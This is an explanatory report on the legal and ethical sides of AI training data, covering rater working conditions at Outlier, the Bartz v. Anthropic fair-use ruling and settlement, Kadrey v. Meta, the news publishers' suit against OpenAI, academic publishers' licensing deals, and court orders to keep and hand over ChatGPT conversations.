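Screen monitoring can expose other people too. If a doctoral student rates answers with a transcript of a patient interview open in the next window, a screen capture could send the patient's words to Scale AI, although the patient agreed only to the student's study. According to RTÉ, OpenAI has reportedly gone further and asked contractors, through a company called Handshake AI, to upload real files from past and current jobs. A scientist's files may contain unpublished results or manuscripts that a journal sent for confidential review.

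Buyers of the model are affected as well. More than half of the surveyed workers who had time targets thought the targets were often too short for accurate work. One former Outlier worker had five minutes to read an essay, grade it and write feedback. Another, an expert in business, had an answer marked down by a reviewer without that expertise. A management scholar who asks a model trained this way to assess business plans depends partly on such judgements. This is a reason to check the model's output against assessments by experts who had enough time, although the model may still be good at the task, since developers can combine many ratings and discard poor ones.

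### How a university would treat the same person

If a psychologist recruited 300 people online to compare pairs of chatbot answers for 20 minutes, she would be giving them almost exactly the same task as an Outlier worker. In the United States, the Common Rule would require her to tell them that taking part is voluntary and that they can refuse or stop without penalty. An ethics board would be unlikely to let her halve the pay of anyone who took 25 minutes, or pay nothing to those who ran out of time.

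She would also have to justify any recording. Aalto University's *POLEMIC/POLWELL Privacy Notice*, for example, limits screenshots in a Finnish study of social media use to four named apps. The researchers use them only to check that their software reads the text correctly, and then destroy them. Outlier's tool, by contrast, captures whatever is on the monitored screen, and Scale AI may use the images against the worker.

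Universities compare less well on pay. The Common Rule sets no minimum hourly rate, and review boards have traditionally worried that a large payment might pressure people into taking part. Any minimum comes from the university, the funder or the recruitment platform. Participants also spend unpaid time looking for studies. The American survey covered people who work through Prolific and Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where many academics recruit, and one Mechanical Turk worker described the constant unpaid search for good tasks. The psychologist's rules apply to her 20-minute study but not to the hour her participant spent finding it.

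One reason the rules differ is that Outlier workers are selling a service, not taking part in a study. If the psychologist hired the same 300 people to label data for her, she might not need a board's approval, and they would have to rely on employment law for protection. Outlier's contractors in the United States are largely covered by neither board review nor employment law. The GDPR protects people in Europe whether or not they are employees, which helps explain why noyb could challenge Outlier's practices without first proving that the freelancers were misclassified.

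Universities have more influence here than they had over Sama because some of the workers are their own students. They can warn doctoral students to close research files before starting a monitored session, and they can cover paid rating work in their rules on outside employment. Higher stipends might also reduce students' need for this work. Clara, the pseudonymous worker IrpiMedia interviewed, joined Outlier as a student because she needed money for rent.

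## Anthropic's pirated books and the law on training

Anthropic downloaded books from shadow libraries in 2021 and 2022 without asking their authors, whereas Outlier's freelancers agree to supply text for pay. In August 2024 three American writers, the novelist Andrea Bartz and the nonfiction authors Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson, sued the company. Their case, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, led to a detailed ruling on whether a developer may train a language model on books without permission, and then to a $1.5 billion settlement.

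### How Anthropic got its books

Most of what outsiders know about Anthropic's pirated books comes from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Fair Use* (2025), in which Judge William Alsup drew heavily on the company's internal documents. In early 2021 Ben Mann, an Anthropic co-founder, downloaded Books3, a collection of 196,640 pirated books. That June he took at least five million copies from Library Genesis (LibGen). In July 2022 Anthropic took at least two million more from the Pirate Library Mirror, a copy of Z-Library, a pirate site that the FBI later shut down. The *Order on Class Certification* in the same case quotes a colleague who responded "zlibrary my beloved" to the news that the mirror was ready.

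Alsup found that Anthropic knew these collections were pirated. He wrote that Anthropic could have bought the books but preferred to steal them to avoid what its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called a "legal/practice/business slog". Staff later became "not so gung ho" about training on pirated books, for legal reasons, but the company kept the files.

In February 2024 Anthropic hired Tom Turvey, who had worked on Google's book-scanning project, to obtain "all the books in the world". He sent an email or two to major publishers about licences and let the talks lapse. Anthropic then spent many millions of dollars on millions of print books, often secondhand copies, whose sale earns authors nothing. Its contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw away the paper.

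Engineers picked sets of books from this library for training. They copied each book, stripped out page numbers and headers, and converted the text into tokens, which the training program copied repeatedly. Anthropic valued books because customers wanted Claude to write well. It could have trained Claude without them by paying staff writers and using more computing power, but that would have cost more.

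### Why training was lawful and the pirate library was not

American judges weigh four factors to decide whether copying is fair use:

- the purpose of the use, including whether it is commercial and whether it is "transformative", meaning that it does something new with the work and does not just replace it;
- the nature of the work, since the law protects novels more strongly than collections of facts;
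- how much the copier took, compared with what the purpose required;
- the effect on the market for the work.

Judges weigh the fair use factors together rather than tallying them. The result in *Bartz* depended on how many uses Anthropic had made of the books. Anthropic argued that training was the only one. The authors argued that collecting a permanent library was a separate use, and Alsup agreed, because Anthropic kept books even after deciding never to train on them. He therefore applied the factors separately to the training copies, the scans of purchased books and the pirated files.

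| Factor | Copies used for training | Scans of purchased books | Pirated library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | For Anthropic | For Anthropic | Against |
| Nature of the work | Against | Against | Against |
| Amount copied | For Anthropic | For Anthropic | Against |
| Effect on the market | For Anthropic | Neutral | Against |
| Result | Fair use | Fair use | Not fair use |

Alsup compared training to a person reading widely and then writing something new. He reasoned that authors can charge for a copy of a book but not for each time a reader remembers it. He assumed, as the authors claimed, that the models had memorised their books almost word for word. This did not change the result, because filters kept the text from reaching users and the authors did not allege that Claude had ever given anyone an infringing copy. The authors also warned that models would produce a flood of competing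 books. Alsup answered that teaching schoolchildren to write well would do the same, and that copyright does not protect authors from competition.

Alsup accepted the scanning for a narrower reason. Anthropic had paid for each print copy, and one digital file replaced one destroyed book. It had paid nothing for the pirated files, and each one replaced a sale. Anthropic's lawyer had conceded at the hearing that a research purpose does not entitle people to "take any textbook you want", because this would destroy the academic publishing market. Alsup wrote that anyone who copies a textbook from a pirate site has infringed already, "full stop", so a historian who gets a colleague's monograph from LibGen can't rely on the merit of her project.

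Before the ruling, Desai and Riedl (2024) argued in *Between Copyright and Computer Science* that a fair purpose does not excuse every way of obtaining a book. They proposed a secure repository where researchers could train models without receiving the books themselves, and authors would get a share of the fees. Anthropic had no such repository available, but it could have bought the books, as it later did.

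Alsup doubted that piracy could ever be excusable when the books were for sale, even if a developer trained on the files at once and then deleted them, but he did not need to decide this. He ordered a trial over the pirated library.

### What $1.5 billion pays for

Alsup allowed the three authors to represent a much larger class of copyright owners, and the two sides filed a settlement in September 2025, so the trial never took place. The *Class Action Settlement Agreement* (2025) covers books from LibGen and the Pirate Library Mirror that have a standard book number and whose owners registered them with the US Copyright Office, normally within five years of publication and before Anthropic's download. These conditions and the removal of duplicates reduced more than seven million files to 482,460 works. Anthropic had five copies of Bartz's novel *The Herd*, for example. The settlement does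 not cover Books3.

American law lets the owner of a registered work claim a sum set by the court without proving any loss. The sum is usually between $750 and $30,000 per work, but a court can award up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. For the 482,460 works in the settlement, the minimum comes to about $362 million, the ordinary maximum to $14.5 billion and the wilful maximum to $72.4 billion. The settlement pays roughly $3,000 per work, which is four times the minimum and 2 percent of the wilful maximum.

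Alsup wrote in his ruling that Claude's annual revenue was over $1 billion, so an award near the ordinary maximum could have ruined Anthropic. He thought the authors' case on the downloading was strong, but they also faced risk because Anthropic had asked an appeals court to undo the class. If the appeal had succeeded, most authors would have had to sue alone or give up.

Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who took over after Alsup retired, approved the deal on 20 July 2026. According to her *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), owners had claimed 440,490 works by April, or 91.3 percent of the list, and had withdrawn another 1,802 through 350 valid requests. She cut the lawyers' fees from the requested $187.5 million to $101.6 million, according to the Daily Journal's *Anthropic settlement wins final approval; judge reduces lawyers' fee request by $86M* (2026). The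 cut leaves about $195 more for each claimed work.

Anthropic pays in four instalments, two of $300 million and two of $450 million. According to the settlement's official website, Anthropic Copyright Settlement, the first payments to owners were scheduled for the week of 23 November, at about 70 percent of each award. The first three instalments, $1.05 billion in total, make up the same share of the $1.5 billion settlement. Entangled Text's *Anthropic's $81.3 billion IPO makes the last $450 million owed to authors* (2026) gives the first payment as $2,203.56 per book, which implies a full award of about $3,150. Faisal reported on 28 November, in *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Payout Begins* (2026), that the money had started to arrive.

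The final instalment of $450 million was due in September 2027, but if Anthropic raises at least $10 billion by selling shares to the public, the agreement requires payment within 30 days of the sale closing. Anthropic did so in November, so the payment is now due around 20 December.

### What the settlement leaves open

Anthropic admitted no wrongdoing or liability, according to a WIRED report quoted in infoDOCKET's *Anthropic Agrees to Pay $1.5 Billion to Settle Lawsuit with Book Authors* (2025). Alsup's ruling that fair use did not excuse the pirate library still stands. But no jury decided whether the infringement was wilful or what damages Anthropic owed, and no appeals court reviewed his view that training is fair use.

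The owners gave up their claims over what Anthropic did with the listed books up to 25 August 2025. They can still sue over anything it did later and over any text that Claude produces. The agreement does not license Anthropic to train on their books. The National Law Review points out that owners of books not on the list keep their claims. But many of those books have no US registration, which would make a lawsuit much harder and less rewarding.

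It is also unclear which models Anthropic trained on the pirated books. Alsup wrote that Anthropic had used parts of all three pirated collections to train various models, and reports such as ABC News' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) describe the files as training material for Claude. But the authors' lawyers announced in Lieff Cabraser's *Landmark Agreement with Anthropic Submitted for Court Approval* (2025) that Anthropic certifies it used nothing from LibGen or the Pirate Library Mirror in any commercial model. Alsup's statement and the certification can both be true if the models trained on those two collections were experiments that Anthropic never sold.

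The certificate is fairly good evidence, since a false one would expose Anthropic to new claims, but no court has tested it. During the lawsuit, Anthropic handed over a spreadsheet showing which data went into which models, then took it back. As the lawyers describe it, the certificate omits Books3. Anthropic has agreed to destroy the files from the other two libraries, but deleting a file does not remove what a model has learned from it.

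### Meta's win and the case for market harm

Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court decided *Kadrey v. Meta*. Thirteen authors, including the novelist Richard Kadrey and the comedian Sarah Silverman, had sued Meta for training its Llama models on books from shadow libraries. Chhabria also ruled that the training was fair use, but his reasoning was much less favourable to developers.

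Chhabria considered harm to the market the most important factor. He rejected Alsup's comparison with schoolchildren because a model, unlike a teacher's pupils, can turn out millions of competing books. In his view, if cheap machine-written novels or news reports reduce sales of human-written ones, copyright law should count the authors' loss, even when the model copies none of their sentences. He expected this "market dilution" to make unlicensed training illegal in many cases.

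Meta won because the 13 authors barely raised the point and offered no useful evidence for it. They argued mainly that Llama could repeat their text and that Meta had deprived them of licence fees. In tests, Llama reproduced no more than about 50 words of any of their books. Both judges rejected the argument about fees because it assumes that the developer needed a licence.

The judges also treated piracy differently. Chhabria judged Meta's downloads by their purpose, which he saw as training, whereas Alsup judged Anthropic's library separately from training. They may have differed partly because Anthropic said it would keep its files forever. Chhabria's ruling applied only to the 13 authors, and it did not decide a claim that Meta had shared pirated books with other people while downloading them. Neither ruling binds other judges.

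### The news publishers against OpenAI and Microsoft

A New York court is now considering the same question, with much more evidence about the market. *The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and other news publishers brought similar cases. OpenAI's handling of users' ChatGPT logs became a separate dispute. The publishers now assert rights in 10.8 million works, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026). If the court awarded the $750 minimum for each, damages would total $8.1 billion. The publishers argue that damages should be counted per article. The law counts a compilation as one work, so the total would be far smaller if the court treated each newspaper issue as a compilation.

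OpenAI and Microsoft have asked for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial. They argue that a model analyses articles to learn how language works and does not republish them. The publishers replied on 23 October 2026 in a brief, which PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026) summarises. They object both to training and to chatbots looking up current articles to answer questions, because they say both uses serve a newspaper's purpose of telling readers the news. They add that the companies' own experts admit the models did not need news articles to work well, and that the companies must show the copying did not harm the market. The public version of the brief is redacted, so outsiders can't yet judge the evidence for these points.

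The US government has sided with the developers, arguing that training on copyrighted text should not expose them to broad liability, according to Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case*. The government's brief may carry some weight, but it does not bind the judge. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, considers the training probably fair, but does not extend that view to fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers. This distinction is persuasive because a reader who gets today's news from ChatGPT has less need to visit the newspaper's site. The judge had not ruled by 2 November and appears not to have ruled since.

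OpenAI published excerpts from 20 supporting briefs, including filings by the Association of Research Libraries and by Authors Alliance, which represents writers who want their work to circulate widely. It left out any briefs that supported the publishers. Still, the libraries have their own reasons to defend fair use. Earlier American rulings relied on it to let university libraries scan books for searching and for readers who can't use print. A literary scholar who counts words across thousands of scanned novels also relies on fair use, and a sweeping defeat for OpenAI could make her work harder to defend.

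### Two European rulings

The European Union has no general fair use rule. A 2019 directive lets people copy works for text and data mining unless the owner has opted out, and lets research organisations do so even if the owner objects. Both rules require lawful access to the works, which a pirate library is unlikely to provide.

In November 2025 a Munich court ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters in Germany. ChatGPT could repeat the lyrics of well-known German songs in response to simple prompts. The court held that the memorised lyrics inside the model were copies, and that the mining exception did not cover them. Alsup had assumed similar memorisation and still found for Anthropic, because the text never reached users.

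The English High Court reached the opposite conclusion that month in Getty Images' case against Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion. It held that the model was not an infringing copy because its weights did not store Getty's photographs. Getty had already dropped its main claim about training for lack of evidence that the training took place in Britain.

Neither decision came from a country's highest court. If the Munich court's view prevails, a German university that downloads an open-weight model for research might also be copying whatever the model has memorised.

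### A paid author who uses Claude

Many of the listed books are scholarly, and university presses share in the money. According to the Authors Guild, which represents American writers, the default for trade and university press books is an even split between author and publisher. Co-authors divide the author's half. Authors who have recovered their rights keep the whole award. Textbooks and professional books from educational publishers have no default, so the split depends on their contracts.

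In *Anthropic Settlement*, University of California Press told authors that it would claim for all its eligible books and that they should file too. Publishers with many eligible books can receive large sums. Strauss (2026), in *Anthropic Settlement Update*, calculates that Bloomsbury, which publishes academic books as well as fiction, stands to receive about $21 million before costs as its half of the payments for 14,087 titles.

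The historian whose monograph Anthropic pirated uses Claude every day to transcribe letters. If a university press published and registered her book, she should receive about $1,575, including about $1,100 in the first payment. That is many times the price of a copy, and she could have opted out and sued instead. Her complaint that Anthropic took her book without paying has largely been answered, though more because a court approved the terms than because she agreed to them. Owners who neither filed for payment nor opted out get nothing and lose their legal claims.

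The payment does much less for an author who objects to training on her book without her consent. If Anthropic's certificate is accurate, the Claude she uses was not trained on the LibGen copy of her monograph. It may have been trained on a secondhand copy that Anthropic bought and scanned. Alsup held this practice to be lawful, and she receives nothing for it. The money therefore compensates her for a file that probably plays no part in her work with Claude, and her reason for objecting remains after she is paid.

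A German colleague of hers may have had a monograph in the same LibGen download and receive nothing, because the press never registered it in the United States. Wolters Kluwer's *The Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement* notes that the class includes foreign owners but they are less likely to have registered. Registration is a reasonable condition for a legal claim, but it has no bearing on whether Anthropic wronged the author. If the historian worried about paying a company that had pirated scholars' books, her own cheque does not remove that worry.

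Anthropic's change of practice matters more to her present use. Buying the 482,460 books at, say, $30 each would have cost about $14.5 million, and the company ended up paying roughly a hundred times as much, $1.5 billion. That is still less than 2 percent of what it raised in November. A company might accept that price for an early lead, but it would be foolish to pay it again when it could buy the books. Anthropic began buying books in 2024, before the authors sued, and nothing in the public record suggests that her subscription now pays for piracy. It does support a company that trains on books without asking their authors. She can reasonably object to that, but her disagreement would be about what the law should allow, not about theft.

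She should mention the payment if she publishes an evaluation of Claude or an article on AI and copyright, as she would mention any other money from a company she writes about. Switching to Llama would not help her German colleague, because Meta also took books from shadow libraries and Chhabria's ruling did not require it to pay for training on them.

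## Academic publishers that sell scholars' work to AI companies

Several large academic publishers now sell AI developers access to scholarly text, usually without asking the scholars who wrote it. Buying access lets developers avoid the legal risk of using pirate libraries. The sales appear to be lawful, but many authors were dismayed to learn of them. The best-documented seller is Informa, the British company that owns Taylor & Francis, whose imprints include Routledge and CRC Press.

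### What Informa sold to Microsoft

Informa announced the deal to its investors in a May 2024 trading update, reproduced in DirectorsTalk's *Informa PLC delivering growth and momentum, strong operating performance* (2024). According to the update, the agreement with Microsoft is non-exclusive and runs until 2027. It includes joint projects, such as an automated citation tool and expert chat assistants for authors and librarians. It also gives Microsoft access to "Advanced Learning content and data" to improve its AI systems. Microsoft agreed to pay more than $10 million for initial access and a further, undisclosed sum in each of the next three years.

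The update does not list titles. The Bookseller, a trade magazine, described the material as book data, while *Inside Higher Ed*, quoted in the UCLA Faculty Association's *AI and your copyrighted work* (2024), reported that the deal covered nearly 3,000 journals. The update mentions Microsoft's Copilot assistant only as a tool for Informa's staff, so a widely shared claim that the text would power Copilot also goes beyond the update.

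Most authors heard nothing until July. Ruth Clemens, a lecturer in modern English literature, told The Bookseller (2024) that she had found out by word of mouth. Authors complained that Taylor & Francis had not informed them, offered them an opt-out or paid them extra. When the magazine asked whether authors could opt out, the publisher's spokesman declined to comment.

In *Routledge Sells Out Authors to AI*, Janet Salmons (2024), an independent scholar with three Routledge books, recounts that an editor told her standard contracts did not let authors opt out of a particular use. An editorial director then told her that two AI companies already had her books and that she could no longer withdraw them. This is a single case, but the editor was describing the publisher's standard contracts.

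In late July 2024 Informa said it expected more than $75 million (£58 million) from AI partnerships that year, equal to about 9 percent of Taylor & Francis's 2023 revenue. It confirmed a second partner but would not name it. Informa's *Group Chief Executive's review*, published in March 2026, refers to "several" AI companies and explains that the 2024 revenue did not recur at the same level. As a result, Taylor & Francis's underlying revenue fell by about 2 percent in 2025. Excluding the AI deals, it grew by just over 3.5 percent.

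Informa now plans to part with Taylor & Francis. *Separation* (2026), a newsletter from the publishing consultancy Clarke & Esposito, reports that Taylor & Francis made an operating profit of £246 million on revenue of £670 million in 2025. The publisher therefore did not need AI money to survive. If Informa sells the business, the buyer would normally take over the authors' contracts, including any right to license their work.

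### Other publishers' deals

Wiley, an American publisher of journals and textbooks, has made AI licensing a regular source of income. Its AI revenue rose from $23 million in the year to April 2024 to $40 million the next year (Publishers Weekly, 2025) and $49 million the year after. One $20 million project also included other publishers' content, so Wiley may have sold work by authors who have never signed anything with it. Growth has since faltered, and *Fewer AI Licenses Drive Wiley to a Soft Quarter* (Hershberger, 2026) reports $14 million from AI licences in the three months to July 2026.

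A Wiley executive told The Scholarly Kitchen (2024), a publishing industry blog, that the deals had mainly covered books but that demand for journals was emerging. Books and journals raise different questions about pay, because journal authors rarely receive royalties.

Nobody outside the industry has a full count of the deals. Ithaka S+R, a nonprofit research group, began tracking public agreements in October 2024 and soon covered six major academic publishers. Digital Scholarship's *Publishers are Selling Papers to Train AIs* quotes the group's Roger Schonfeld as saying there were probably other, undisclosed deals. Logue (2026), in *Outsell AI Licensing Deal Tracker*, counts more than 90 public deals by June 2026, but that count covers the whole professional information market, which is much wider than academic publishing.

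In some newer deals, AI companies pay for each use of a paper instead of for training. In October 2026 six publishers, including Sage and the BMJ Group, agreed to share more than 20 million papers with Redpine, a Swedish company that gives AI firms access to non-public data. According to Times Higher Education's *Publishers to share 20 million research papers with AI start-up* (2026), Redpine must pay both publishers and authors per use. A developer may never need a paper again after training a model on it, but a publisher can charge each time a program looks up the paper to answer a question, and the program can show the user where the answer came from.

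### Why publishers don't have to ask

Journal authors usually transfer copyright to the publisher or grant it an exclusive licence. Book authors more often keep the copyright in name but let the publisher sell further rights, such as translations, extracts and inclusion in databases. If a sociologist signed such a contract with Routledge in 2015, Routledge could sell Microsoft access to her work in 2024 without contacting her. Wiley also takes the view that its contracts permit such sales. Its executive Josh Jarrett told The Bookseller that author contracts typically cover "different forms of licensing" and that Wiley pays royalties whenever it licenses a work.

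Salmons objects that she could not have agreed to the training of language models in contracts she signed before such models existed. The legal strength of this argument depends on the contract's wording. In 2001 an American judge refused to stop a company from selling e-books of novels that Random House published, because the authors had probably given Random House only the right to publish them "in book form". The argument is much weaker when a contract transfers all rights in all media, as academic contracts often do.

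Boston College Law Library's *Copyright, Author's Rights, and Generative AI* distinguishes publishers that signed deals with AI companies on behalf of all their contributors from those that offered each author an agreement or addendum to sign. Cambridge University Press took the second approach in 2024. The Textbook & Academic Authors Association (TAA, 2024) credits both Cambridge and Oxford University Press with "more measured approaches".

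Many authors never answer such letters, and some have died, so a publisher can sell their books under an opt-out system but not under an opt-in one. Authors also need to be able to opt out before the publisher hands over the files, since a developer can't easily remove one book from a trained model. For this reason, Clemens argued that any opt-out Taylor & Francis offered after its sale would no longer work.

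It is unclear how many scholars would refuse to have their work sold to AI companies. Most of the published reactions come from people angry enough to post or give interviews, and contented scholars had little reason to do either. Some may want payment more than a veto. In 2024 the Authors' Licensing and Collecting Society, which collects fees for British writers, was surveying authors about a collective licence for AI use, in which a central body licenses many writers' work and shares out the fees.

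### Consent, money and credit

Publishers answer the complaint about consent by pointing to the contract. The Taylor & Francis editor who wrote to Salmons added that licensing is part of a publisher's job, because it helps authors' ideas "make the fullest possible contribution". But a scholar who signed a standard contract to get a first book published had little power to change it, and may have agreed to the sale of translations without having any view on AI. Asking hundreds of thousands of authors individually would be slow and expensive, but publishers could have told them about the sales quickly and at little expense. Informa told its investors two months before most authors found out.

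Publishers also argue that models should learn from reviewed work. Taylor & Francis' *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* maintains that models are more likely to be inaccurate if their sources contain errors or come from public web pages. This is plausible, since a nurse who asks a chatbot about drug interactions is probably better off if it learned from pharmacology textbooks as well as internet forums. However, the page doesn't measure the benefit, and the argument supports licensing in general, not licensing without asking authors. It would justify overriding them only if so many refused that the models became noticeably worse.

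Salmons replies that a model breaks up work that makes sense only as a whole. Her books present a taxonomy of collaboration, and a fragment of it could mislead on its own. Training does not store a book as a set of fragments, but she is right that nothing guarantees a model will reproduce her system accurately. A better answer for publishers is that refusing a licence may not keep a book out of a model, since Anthropic and Meta both took books from shadow libraries. A licence at least brings payment and some contractual limits.

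The publishers reply that authors receive royalties according to their contracts, and Informa has told shareholders that its AI deals produced "additional royalties for authors". This can be true even though many authors received nothing, because journal contracts seldom provide for royalties. Book royalties may also be tiny. If a publisher licensed 100,000 books for $10 million, each would bring in $100, and an author with a 10 percent royalty would get $10. These figures are hypothetical, since Taylor & Francis has published neither the number of books nor the royalties paid. By comparison, the historian whose monograph Anthropic pirated should receive about $1,575, partly because her payment settles an infringement claim rather than buying permission to use the work.

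Publishers can fairly say that they paid for editing, production and decades of storage. Informa also planned to put a third of its AI profit into technology, open research and AI products. But universities and public funders paid for most of the research, and they get no share of the licence fees either. Redpine's promise to pay authors per use could bring journal authors income they have never had, though a rarely read paper would earn very little.

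Credit is the hardest complaint to answer, because scholars get jobs and grants partly based on citations. Training keeps no record of which article contributed to which sentence in a model's output. Informa's agreement with Microsoft includes "alignment on the importance of detailed citation references", which is much weaker than a duty to cite. The agreement also limits how much text Microsoft's systems may reproduce word for word. This limit protects book sales but does little for the author's reputation, since a close paraphrase without a citation is still plagiarism by academic standards.

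Wiley calls attribution and a record of where data came from "essential components of ethical AI development", according to Research Information's *Wiley issues position statement on AI content “scraping”*. Publishers may struggle to enforce such principles. One publisher, commenting on Schonfeld (2024), *Tracking the Licensing of Scholarly Content to LLMs*, wrote that a buyer had promised to use its content only for learning, but that the publisher was unsure how anyone would monitor this. Ithaka S+R's *Generative AI Licensing Agreement Tracker* treats citation as an unsettled question, along with how a correction or retraction would reach a trained model. For example, a model trained on a paper reporting a fraudulent drug trial may keep repeating the result after the journal marks the paper as retracted on its website.

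### Open-access articles as training data

Authors who publish open access usually release their articles under a Creative Commons licence, a standard permission that applies to everyone. The most permissive common version, CC BY, lets anyone copy, adapt and sell the work if they credit the author. Microsoft would not need to pay Taylor & Francis for such an article, although it might pay for a clean, complete set of files. Other Creative Commons licences forbid commercial use (NC) or the sharing of altered versions (ND).

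How Creative Commons licences apply to AI training remains disputed. The licences impose conditions only where the law requires permission. If training is fair use, as two American judges held in 2025, a developer may train even on an article whose licence forbids commercial use. If training needs permission, a developer that trains on a CC BY article has to give credit. The licence allows developers to give credit in any "reasonable manner", but it is unclear whether a public list of training articles would be enough or whether the model would have to cite them in its answers. It is also unsettled whether a model counts as an altered version of the texts it was trained on. The Munich and London courts have disagreed about whether a model's weights can contain copies of them.

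Some advocates of openness have reconsidered. The Yale biologist C. Brandon Ogbunu writes in Undark's *Revisiting the 'Research Parasite' Debate in the Age of AI* (2024) that he once held almost libertarian views on data. He now thinks authors should probably be able to protect their work and be paid when others profit from it. But an author who chooses a licence that forbids commercial use in order to keep out Microsoft also prevents a small publisher in Nairobi from printing the article in a textbook, and the restriction may not stop Microsoft.

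### When the seller is the scholar's own publisher

A researcher who refuses to use ChatGPT because of OpenAI's training data may edit a Routledge journal whose archive Informa has sold. She can't easily avoid the buyers, because the only one Informa has named is Microsoft. But she has more influence over her publisher than over an AI developer. Before signing a book contract, she can ask for a clause that excludes AI training or requires her consent. Editors can raise the matter when they renew their agreements, and a learned society that owns its journal can negotiate the publisher's licensing terms. A junior scholar who needs a book for tenure may not feel able to insist, so senior authors and societies are better placed to make these requests.

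The sales also make it harder to keep test questions out of a model's training data. An economist might write an exam from a paywalled Routledge textbook, assuming that crawlers could not have collected it, but Routledge may have licensed the book to the developer. Paywalled text is therefore no longer safe test material unless the publisher confirms that it has not licensed the text. Questions written after the model's training ended would be safer.

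The people scholars interview also have an interest in these sales. A book on domestic violence may quote women who agreed to appear, under false names, in an academic publication. Anyone could already read their words, so the added risk is probably small, but most of them will not have expected a technology company to buy the book as training data. Researchers who plan to publish long interview extracts could mention this possibility on the consent form and ask the publisher about its licensing policy before they promise participants anything about who will use their words.

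## ChatGPT conversations kept and handed over in the New York Times lawsuit

Interviewees' words can also reach an AI company long before publication if a researcher pastes a transcript into a chatbot to summarise it. A court, as well as the company, may then decide how long the text is kept and who sees it. In 2025 a New York court ordered OpenAI to keep conversations that ChatGPT users had deleted. It later ordered the company to give 20 million conversations to *The New York Times* and the other publishers suing it for copyright infringement. OpenAI opposed both orders.

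The orders covered different conversations. The deleted conversations that OpenAI still holds date from April to September 2025, while the 20 million date from December 2022 to November 2024.

### The order to keep deleted conversations

The publishers object to OpenAI training on their articles and also claim that ChatGPT repeats those articles to users. To prove the repetition, they needed records of real conversations. In January 2025 they complained that OpenAI was destroying some of these records, because it normally removes a conversation from its systems within 30 days of a user deleting it.

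Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who supervises the exchange of evidence, at first refused to make OpenAI keep everything. She asked whether the company could set deleted conversations aside or anonymise them. She also described a hypothetical user who reads *Times* articles through ChatGPT without paying, hears about the lawsuit and asks OpenAI to delete the chats. By May OpenAI had not told her whether it would save such conversations. On 13 May Wang's *Order* (2025) directed OpenAI to "preserve and segregate" all ChatGPT output that it would otherwise delete, even if a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law might require it.

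OpenAI replied that it already had tens of billions of conversations for the publishers to sample, so the deleted ones would add little. Three days later, Wang's second *Order* (2025) rejected that argument because OpenAI had not shown that deleted conversations resembled the rest. OpenAI (2025) then appealed to Judge Sidney Stein, who is hearing the case, and argued that the order threatened the privacy of hundreds of millions of people. On 26 June, Stein refused to lift the order. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), he thought it a "permissible inference" that some users delete chats because they are infringing copyright. Most people surely delete chats for more ordinary reasons, but even a small group of infringers could make the deleted chats different from the others.

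According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order covered ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team, a plan for small organisations that OpenAI later renamed Business. It also covered the API, except for customers with a "zero data retention" agreement, under which OpenAI never stores their prompts or the answers. It did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise, for large organisations, or ChatGPT Edu, for universities. If a doctoral student in Chicago deleted an interview from her Plus account in June 2025, OpenAI therefore kept a copy, which it would not have done if she had used a university's Edu account.

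The two sides later agreed to end the arrangement, and the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) released OpenAI from saving newly deleted chats as of 26 September 2025. OpenAI had to keep the data it had already saved, except for requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It must also keep saving the output of accounts linked to nearly 90 web domains, mostly little-known news sites, wherever their users are.

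In October 2025 OpenAI said that only a small legal and security team could open the remaining data, and that it would not give the data to the *Times* "at this time". The data go back to April, a month before the order, probably because chats that users deleted in April were still awaiting removal.

### The order to hand over 20 million conversations

The publishers first proposed a sample of more than 1.4 billion conversations, then asked the court for 120 million, and finally accepted 20 million. In August 2025 they picked the conversations from a list that gave details such as dates but no text, and OpenAI began removing names, contact details and other identifiers. According to OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy* (2025), the sample came only from consumer accounts and excluded Business, Enterprise, Edu and API customers.

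OpenAI did not want the publishers to see the whole sample. It proposed searching the sample for keywords and for runs of words that matched their articles, and handing over only the conversations it found. The publishers themselves estimated that between 0.001 and 0.006 percent of conversations, or 200 to 1,200 of the 20 million, were relevant in this way. For the rest, OpenAI offered statistics on how people used ChatGPT.

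In a memorandum to Stein, OpenAI (2025) argued that taking out names does not make a conversation harmless if the user has described their finances or immigration status. It recalled that AOL published the search queries of 650,000 anonymised users in 2006, and that two *Times* reporters then identified one of them. OpenAI also complained of a double standard, because Wang had let the *Times* withhold its own staff's chats with OpenAI's models.

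The publishers, filing as the News Plaintiffs (2025), described the privacy concern as "simply a pretext" for withholding evidence. They pointed to a music publishers' lawsuit in which Anthropic had produced a sample of five million records. OpenAI answered that Anthropic had volunteered its sample, so no judge had weighed the users' privacy.

Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million conversations in November 2025 and confirmed the order in December. She reasoned that conversations that copied articles would help the publishers, and that the others mattered to OpenAI's defence, which relies partly on the many other uses of ChatGPT. She considered the users protected by the removal of identifiers and by a protective order, which limits who may see evidence and what they may do with it. OpenAI says the *Times*'s outside lawyers and their technical consultants get access.

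Stein upheld the decision on 5 January 2026 (National Law Review, *When Chats Become Evidence*, 2026). He wrote that Wang's rulings were "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law" (ABA Journal, *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*). This test is lenient and did not require him to decide whether he would have ordered the same thing himself.

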